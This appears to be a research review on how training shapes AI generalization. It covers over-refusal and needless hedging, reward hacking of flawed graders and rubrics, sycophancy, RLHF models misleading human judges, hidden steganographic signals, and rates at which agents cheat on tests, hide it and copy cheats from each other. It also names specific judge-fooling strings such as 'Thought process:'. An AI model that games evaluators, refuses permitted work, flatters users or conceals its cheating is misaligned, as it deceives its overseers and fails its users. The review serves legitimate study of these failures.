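Training on a red cross raises the value of a blue cross by 1.8, but that of a red ring by only 0.7. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first 58% of the time and the ring first 9% of the time. Earlier goals also persist. After a second stage of training on red rings, the blue cross has a value of 0.1, compared with −1.8 for an agent trained only on red rings. In the model, a familiar feature also limits learning about a new one, because if red already has some value, a red goal reaches 1/τ sooner and training stops before the agent has learned much about the new shape. This resembles blocking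 in animal conditioning.

For training histories left out of the fit, the model's predictions had an average KL divergence of 0.153 from the agents' actual choices, compared with 0.368 for a guess that all outcomes were equally likely and 0.207 for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, at 0.155, so order explains little of the overall variation.

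These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single run for each training history. The preference for shape may not hold elsewhere, since Langosco and colleagues' agent chose colour over shape when it pursued the yellow gem. The more general finding is that the whole training history affects what a policy pursues in new situations, in a partly predictable way.

### Excessive refusal and excessive hedging

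Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often refuse harmless ones that resemble them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this to harmless wording in the harmful training requests. One such request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. A model that learns to refuse it can come to associate refusal with filing cabinets and documents as well as with theft.

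To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep the rest, for example by asking how to open the cabinet legally. They then fine-tuned a model with few safeguards on refusals of harmful requests, mixed with ordinary answers to harmless ones. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests rose from under 4% to 71%. It refused 45% of versions that shared less with the originals. The last stage of training used imitation, so overextended refusals do not depend on learning from verdicts.

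When a model trained on verdicts refuses too much, the evaluator may have been wrong or the policy may have overgeneralized. Suppose the model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. To find out why, developers could have the training evaluator score both the refusal and a good answer. If the refusal scores higher, the evaluator is wrong and the policy did what earned points. If the answer scores higher, the policy overgeneralized. The two could also score the same if the evaluator checks only for harmful content, in which case its verdicts wouldn't favor either response.

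The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these cases. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two standard tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, which count refusals of harmless prompts with risky-sounding language. A high count shows that something went wrong, but not whether to correct the evaluator or widen the training data. *SAVeR²* (2026) does some of both by adding harmless prompts to training and rewarding useful answers to them.

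The same test works for excessive hedging, such as a warning to consult an expert after a simple factual answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on honesty in language models, argues that human raters prefer confident answers and that RLHF therefore discourages expressions of doubt. If so, a model that hedges too much probably didn't learn to do so from raters' verdicts on simple questions. It may have learned caution where caution was right, for example on medical questions, and applied it to simple ones too. But a reward model could also favor any disclaimer, in which case the evaluator would be at fault. The essay doesn't measure either effect, so each model has to be checked separately.

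### When broad extension is wanted

Developers can't train a model on every situation, so they often want good behaviour to spread well beyond the cases they reward. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it does in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate difficult conversations to test each one. Each conversation had criteria for scoring the answer. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, while a comparison model was trained on ordinary data with the same total computing power. The experiment covers only reinforcement learning, a late stage of training.

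The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other topics. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did better by a statistically significant margin on 30 evaluations and worse by a statistically significant margin on three.

A narrower experiment gives stronger evidence that the behaviour spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, again for 5% of training. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although the health conversations contained no such tasks.

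The improvement came from the verdicts, not from the conversations themselves. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but scored the answers for general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations. With the original scoring, it improved significantly on seven. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens a character the model can already play, and that the rewarded traits belong to that character. This resembles the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues in which verdicts on one set of questions selected all of Alice's behaviour, good and bad. Misconduct can also spread from narrow training.

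Some of the spread was probably unwanted. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety-related evaluations, where many refusals were appropriate. Refusals do not explain the overall gains, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused.

An example from Jagadeesh and colleagues shows that it can be hard to tell whether a hedge is excessive. A user whose eyes itch every spring asks for a definitive cause. The comparison model answers that it is hay fever. The model with trait training says that allergies are by far the most likely cause but that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. Jagadeesh and colleagues present the second answer as better calibrated, but some users would call it needless hedging. Scoring both answers again would show which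 one the evaluator prefers, but not whether that preference is right.

The trained behaviour also lasted through fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The model's score on general questions about its values fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Because the comparison model lacked ordinary reinforcement learning as well as trait training, the trait training may not explain the whole difference. The study didn't train a model to imitate good answers to the same conversations, so it can't show that good behaviour generalizes further when learned from verdicts than from examples.

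### What imitators copy by accident

An imitator can also rely on the wrong feature of its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it fails to brake.

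As a result, giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues added the player's previous action to each frame of the video game Pong. The imitator became better at predicting the expert's moves in recordings it had not trained on, but got lower scores when it played. They cite a driving simulation with the same pattern. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it, but had almost twice as many collisions when driving. *GABRIL* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by using records of where human players looked.

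Language models can copy the style of their examples without the knowledge behind it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of questions. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, but many of those answers were false.

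ChatGPT's style appears in every example, whereas any particular fact may appear once or never, so a small model can learn the style much more easily. When Gudibande and colleagues instead used about 6,000 examples of one kind of factual question, the model's accuracy on such questions came close to ChatGPT's. These results come from 2023 models and don't show that imitation can teach only style. Ren and colleagues later found that capable models can learn methods of reasoning from suitable examples. Training on verdicts might not have solved the problem either, because the raters liked the false answers, and training on their scores could have rewarded the same confident style.

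### Both kinds of training on the same task

De Haan and colleagues used verdicts to correct confused imitators. They trained one network with different parts of its input hidden, so that it contained a separate policy for every choice of inputs. They then ran these policies and used each episode's total score to find which inputs to keep. On two simple control tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, in which the policy trains on a discriminator's scores, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on one of these tasks, a simulated hopping robot, and never did better than chance on three Atari games. Verdicts worked quickly here because they were needed only to select among policies that imitation had already trained.

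*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains why acting helps. In the recordings, the brake light and braking always go together. Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake, and a learner that acts for itself can discover that waiting for the light before braking leads to a crash. But this works only for features that the learner's own actions can separate. The CoinRun agent could not change the coin's position, so it could not learn from practice on the training levels that the coin mattered rather than the right-hand end.

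Learning from scores is therefore not a general solution. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that imitation learning, improved by randomly hiding whole objects during training, outperformed methods that infer a reward from demonstrations and then practise extensively. The evaluator can also rely on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which reward functions fitted to people's preferences did so even with large numbers of comparisons. A policy that faithfully follows such a reward has not overgeneralized, because the mistake is in its evaluator.

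Xue and colleagues report figures for language models trained both ways on the same problem, though they do not compare the two. They trained Llama3-Uncensored to refuse harmful requests, once by SFT and once by reinforcement learning with a rule-based check for harmful responses. Both runs used Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, as the harmless data.

| Requests | Before | After SFT | After RL |
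|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Database queries, refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| General requests, refused | 5% | 57.2% | 6.7% |
| Harmless versions of harmful requests, refused | 10% | 96% | 67% |
| OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.2% |

After imitation training by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused almost everything, even school mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly refused the most dangerous-looking prompts just as often, but it still answered nearly all ordinary requests. One likely reason is that a model that never refuses mathematics problems produces no such refusals to reinforce. The reinforcement learning also had a KL penalty, which SFT lacked. Xue and colleagues do not say whether the two runs were otherwise comparable,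 and they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Changing the harmless data reduced refusals in both cases. Xue and colleagues replaced Alpaca's roughly 22,000 examples with 248 built from the cleaned-up harmful requests. Refusals of mathematics problems after SFT fell to 1%. On OR-Bench's hardest prompts, refusals fell to 59% after SFT and 57% after reinforcement learning, but both models also answered harmful requests more often.

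## How policies exploit an evaluator's blind spots

Reward hacking, unlike overgeneralization, starts with a wrong verdict. An evaluator's *blind spots* are the kinds of output it overrates. Nearly every evaluator has some, and they do little harm until a policy is trained on that evaluator's verdicts.

Suppose a program that checks answers to mathematics problems reliably rejects ordinary mistakes but accepts any answer that ends with a certain phrase. At first, the policy solves 30% of the problems correctly, and one answer in 1,000 happens to end with the phrase. In each round, the policy retrains on its own approved answers. Answers with the phrase always pass, while the others pass 30% of the time, so the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, per round. The phrase appears in 58% of answers after six rounds and in 94% after eight. If answers with the phrase are wrong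 and the others are still correct 30% of the time, then after eight rounds the pass rate has risen from 30% to 96%, while the share of problems solved correctly has fallen from 30% to 2%.

The policy can learn to exploit the checker's flaw without any information that the flaw exists. A test of the checker before training would probably have missed the flaw, because the checker would have wrongly accepted only one answer in 1,000. Training then shifted the policy toward answers that would have been rare in the test. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes the same process in RLHF, where the policy keeps changing while the reward model stays fixed, so the reward model's errors grow.

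A policy that gets only scores can't exploit a blind spot unless it sometimes produces outputs that fall within it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates this risk before training from how often a policy writes a certain kind of empty answer and how often a judge accepts it. For one judge, the researchers expected fewer than 0.17 rewarded empty answers per training step, or about 50 over 300 steps, and decided that a training run wasn't worthwhile. For another judge, which a policy had exploited, the total was about 300. A generator that receives the evaluator's gradient isn't limited in this way, because the gradient can lead it to outputs it has never produced.

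### What an imitator does with the same flaw

If one example in 1,000 ends with the phrase, an imitator learns to end about one answer in 1,000 with it. Training doesn't push the rate higher, because the checker plays no part in it and the phrase has no advantage over any other ending. An imitator copies its examples' mistakes at roughly the rate they occur, whether or not an evaluator would reward them.

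An imitator can still learn to exploit a blind spot if developers use the flawed checker to choose its examples. In the example above, one round of filtering raises the phrase's share from 0.1% to 0.33%. The share rises further only if the developers collect new answers from the trained model and filter again, which turns the procedure into learning from verdicts.

Policies that imitate examples of cheating can also learn to cheat in new cases. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on examples in which cheating did only minor harm. On tasks where cheating required significant harm, its rate of cheating rose from 28% to 78%. The experiment changed only the last stage of training. Someone had to provide the examples of cheating, whereas a policy trained on verdicts can find ways to cheat by itself.

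### Image classifiers and visual critics

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed how large an image classifier's blind spots can be. They generated abstract patterns, altered them at random, and kept the changes that raised the classifier's confidence that a pattern belonged to a given class. The search did not train a policy, but it relied on scores alone. After 5,000 rounds, a classifier for 1,000 kinds of object had a median confidence of 88% in the patterns, most of which were unrecognizable. The pattern for a school bus consisted of yellow and black stripes. Such stripes help distinguish a school bus from the other 999 classes, and the training pictures did little to make the classifier's confidence depend on the rest of the bus.

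CycleGAN, a system built from GANs, learns to translate between two kinds of picture, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs to copy. One generator turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. A discriminator scores how realistic the map looks, and a second score measures how closely the rebuilt photograph matches the original. Maps leave out details such as marks on a roof, so the rebuilt photograph should lack them. Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that it included them anyway. The first generator had encoded the details in the map as a faint pattern that people can hardly see, and the second had learned to decode it. The researchers could make the second generator produce a different photograph of their choice by adding faint patterns of their own to a map.

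This happened throughout CycleGAN's training, though the second score is partly imitation because it compares the rebuilt picture with a real one. Neither score penalized hidden information.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2024) further trained Stable Diffusion, which had learned from example pictures, on scores from LLaVA, a model that accepts pictures and text. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add garbled words resembling that number to the picture. LLaVA gave these pictures high scores even when the number of animals was wrong.

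Anyone who looks at the pictures can spot that failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (October 2026) described one that developers could easily miss. They started with a robot policy that had learned by imitation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14%. They then trained it against Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt.

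Over five training runs, training against Robometer raised the success rate by an average of 10.2 percentage points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. When Luo and colleagues instead used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The difference carried over to a physical robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before this last stage of training, 24% after training against Robometer, and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

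Robometer scored successes only slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average for all attempts was 0.32, because most failed attempts made little progress. Since successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored above this average, training made both more common. Developers who checked only the success rate would have seen it improve and missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures. Robometer's overall accuracy also looked good, since it ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

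Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict the results of a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. The researchers therefore predicted that training would favour the decoy when it stood in the second position, but not in two other arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with the decoy in that position and fell from 18% to zero in each of the other two arrangements.

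### People and reward models

People who judge answers also have blind spots, one of which leads to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) gives a condition for it that matches the one for drawers. Mild optimization makes a model endorse users' false statements more often exactly when the reward model scores such endorsements above the average of the model's current answers, even if a good correction would score higher still.

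In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

People can also approve a wrong answer because they can't find the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge whether language models had correctly answered questions about long texts and solved programming problems. After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no more accurate than before. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The models had learned to select or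 invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

Wen and colleagues then repeated the last stage of training with a correct reward, which gave points only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than before. On the programming problems, people's confidence also better matched whether the programs were correct. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the misleading behaviour, since the correct reward gave no points for persuasive mistakes.

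A reward model picks up some of its judges' errors and adds its own. Huang and colleagues list features that policies exploit, including length, formatting, certain phrases and emojis. Apologies could be another. An apology is appropriate after a mistake, so the better answer may include one in many of the comparisons used to train a reward model. If the reward model learns to reward the apology itself, a policy can get more reward by apologizing when nothing is wrong. An imitator trained on the better answers would also apologize, but only about as often as apologies appear in those answers.

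### Rubrics and answer checkers

For questions without a single right answer, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how policies exploit such graders. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once against GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, and once against GPT-OSS-120B, a much stronger one. The training grader's marks gave the *proxy score*, which the policy trains on. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same rubrics to give a *reference score*, which is more trusted and kept out of training.

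With the weak grader, the proxy score rose sharply while the reference score soon levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited to the policy that all three panel members judged it had not met. During training, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly given credit in only 10% of its decisions on medical criteria and 20% on scientific ones, according to a majority of the panel. The two measures are not directly comparable, because one covers all decisions and the other only new credit, but they illustrate that a grader's initial accuracy may be a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

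Many of the errors were simple ones, in which the grader gave credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, only implied a required statement, or was merely on the right topic. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the policy trained with the weak grader scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

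Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. The panel preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to correctness or things it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong, so the policy could earn points by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this explanation rests on correlations, because they did not change the rubrics' balance and train again.

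Some language models approve mathematical answers that have no content, even when checking them against a known solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls such answers "master keys", which include single symbols and generic openings such as "Thought process:". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that a policy discovered these keys during training and ended up writing little more than the openings. The policy had already learned to write by imitation, and this last stage of training destroyed much of what it could do.

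Newer checkers still differ widely in how often they accept empty answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tried such answers on 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of them and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected every other string. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, given the same instructions, accepted a single opening brace on 84.7%. A policy that never answers with a lone brace would not find this large blind spot by sampling.

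### How well the remedies work

One remedy is to use several reward models and train the policy on a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Suppose five reward models each overrate a certain kind of bad answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same answer once in 100,000 times. If they always make the same errors, the extra four add no protection.

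Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This model labelled the training data for several smaller reward models and then measured the quality of the policy's answers. Combining the smaller models' scores cautiously reduced exploitation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing quality. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that policies still exploited errors that all the reward models in a group shared. Mahmoud and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Their weak grader made about seven times as many errors as their strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. Several evaluators therefore help most when they differ in more than their random seeds.

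Developers can also retrain the evaluator on the outputs that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added their meaningless patterns to the training data as a separate class. For the classifier with 1,000 classes, the median confidence that new searches reached fell from 88% to 12%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, new searches still produced meaningless patterns with 99.99% confidence, even after 15 rounds of retraining. Zhao and colleagues had more success with a narrower flaw. They trained a checker on answers that were cut off after the first sentence and labelled as wrong, and it then rejected nearly all the master keys.

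Both of those repairs were made outside training, but *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revised the evaluator every five steps while the policy was training. A language model examined the policy's recent answers and their scores, looked for a fault in the scoring, and proposed several changes. These could alter the criteria, how the evaluator scored them or how it combined the scores. *EvoRS* then scored the same answers with the old and new versions, and adopted a change only if it corrected the fault without spoiling other scores.

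Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing tasks and counted answers that showed known forms of reward hacking, using categories hidden from the designer. The share of such answers rose from 7.7% before training to 13.8% after training with a fixed rubric, but fell to 6.5% with the changing evaluator. Writing quality rose slightly, from 54.9 to 56.3 with the fixed rubric and to 57.0 with the changing evaluator.

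The final version of the evaluator was less useful when Li and colleagues kept it fixed throughout a new run. Writing quality reached only 56.3, and role-play quality ended at 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9 and below the 65.7 reached with the changing evaluator. An evaluator that corrects the faults of one policy may therefore fail to guide another policy, or the same policy at an earlier stage.

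Retraining needs a trustworthy source of corrections. Huang and colleagues update part of their reward model after every step and give it access to the policy's internal activity, which takes little extra computation. This raised the policy's win rate on a standard test of chat answers by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. But for each question, the method treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as the better example and the one it scored lowest as the worse. If the highest-scoring answer exploits a blind spot, the update can reinforce the error. The gains show that the method can improve the evaluator on average, but it includes no outside judgment that could catch such a mistake.

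Better checks have produced some of the clearest improvements. With Mahmoud and colleagues' strong grader, the share of new credit that the whole panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When judged without a rubric, overall quality declined less than half as much as with the weak grader. But the strong grader costs much more to run, and it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

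Luo and colleagues removed a specific blind spot almost completely. After each attempt in the simulator, they returned every object the instruction did not name to its original place, re-rendered the pictures, and had Robometer score the new ones. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the new pictures showed it where it had started. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. In the stacking arrangement where the policy had come to favor the decoy, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the pictures without moving anything back did not help. The method needs a simulator and a known flaw, so it can't protect against errors nobody has noticed.

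Developers can look for such flaws before training by collecting attempts from the starting policy, labelling the kinds of failure, and checking whether the evaluator scores any kind above the attempts it competes with. This check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main experiments, though they made two of the predictions after training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it can only find a flaw if developers think of the right category of failure and the starting policy already produces it.

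*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave programming agents problems on which it was easy to cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. Extra tests withheld from the agents hardly improved the detection of cheating, while a language model that judged the solutions was very good at recognizing clear cases. If developers then trained a policy to satisfy that judge, the training would reward cheating that the judge missed.

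Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that a policy has stopped improving, which takes little compute to measure. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In every main run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers can use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't correct the evaluator.

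### How often leading models cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published test results for 20 current models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. The table adds Gray Swan's results for four more models, as reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

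| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies' newest models cheat far less than most rivals on this test, but a comparison of current models doesn't show how much any company has improved. The figures also describe finished systems, so they can't show which stage of training caused or reduced the cheating.

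Other evidence suggests a recent improvement, at least at OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for cheating, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was much less likely to bypass controls or take destructive actions. A critical essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, responds that the two models still misbehaved about equally often in more realistic settings. Two Anthropic models from earlier in 2026 showed a smaller improvement. On programming problems with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's own tests.

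Models cheat much more often when cheating is an easy way to pass a hard test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) reports on 22 models that attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Of the attempts that passed, 37.1% involved cheating, such as searching for published solutions or reading the answer from the test system's files. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

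Agents can also learn cheats from one another, so once one agent finds a blind spot, others can exploit it without searching for it themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) describes experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem, with no earlier submissions in view, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not.

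## How exploitation grows with optimization

An evaluator's errors do more damage the harder developers search for high scores. The simplest search is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n answers to a question, and the evaluator selects the one with the highest score. Because n alone sets the strength of the search, the effect of the evaluator's errors is easier to calculate than in training.

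### Choosing the best of n answers

An answer's proxy score is its true quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they contribute equally to a high score on average. An answer that scores 3 therefore has an average true quality of 1.5, and half of any gain in proxy score is real on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when errors are normal, the real share of the gain is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the error has three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain is real.

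| n | KL divergence from the policy | Average proxy score of the chosen answer | Its average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The KL divergence here is log n − (n − 1)/n. With errors of this kind, the gap between score and quality widens as n grows, but quality keeps rising. Quality can stall or fall only if the errors have heavier tails or depend on quality.

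### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of values above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to an evaluator's score, treated as the sum of an answer's quality and the evaluator's error. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in quality from selecting only answers that score above a threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

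A KL penalty does not rule out exploitation. Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. If a new policy raises the total probability of those answers to 1% and leaves the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged, the average score rises by about 15. The KL divergence is about 0.15, which is the new probability times the log of the factor by which it grew, 0.01 × log(10,000,000), minus a small correction.

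Another policy could do the same with answers that score above a million, raising their probability to 1 in 100,000. The average score again rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is now only 0.0003. Higher thresholds can bring the divergence as close to zero as one likes, and the same method can produce larger gains. Yet almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes. With normally distributed errors, the same gain requires a larger KL divergence at higher thresholds, because extreme scores are much rarer.

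The proof shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them, because a policy that learns from scores alone would first have to produce one of these extremely rare answers. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that scores on text written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually high. Producing the best of these sequences 1% of the time would raise a policy's average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

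If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises quality without limit. In experiments, however, quality declines, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to errors that depend on quality. In one of their examples, the evaluator scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of the average. The score is still right on average at every level of quality. Yet answers that score 2 have an average quality of 0.88, while those that score 4 average only 0.29, because mediocre answers with large positive errors far outnumber outstanding ones.

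### How quality rises and falls

Measuring such a decline takes more human judgments than most researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. This model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. They then optimized answers against a smaller model's score, the proxy score, and used the large model's score as the reference score. The answers came from GPT-3 models that had already learned from human-written examples, so the reinforcement-learning results concern only the last stage of training.

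As optimization increased, the reference score first rose and then fell. One question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a reference score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. Its proxy score was 0.90 and its reference score −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in reference score is

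best of n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is a − 2b d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, which gives

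d = e^(a/b − 1), with height b e^(a/b − 1)

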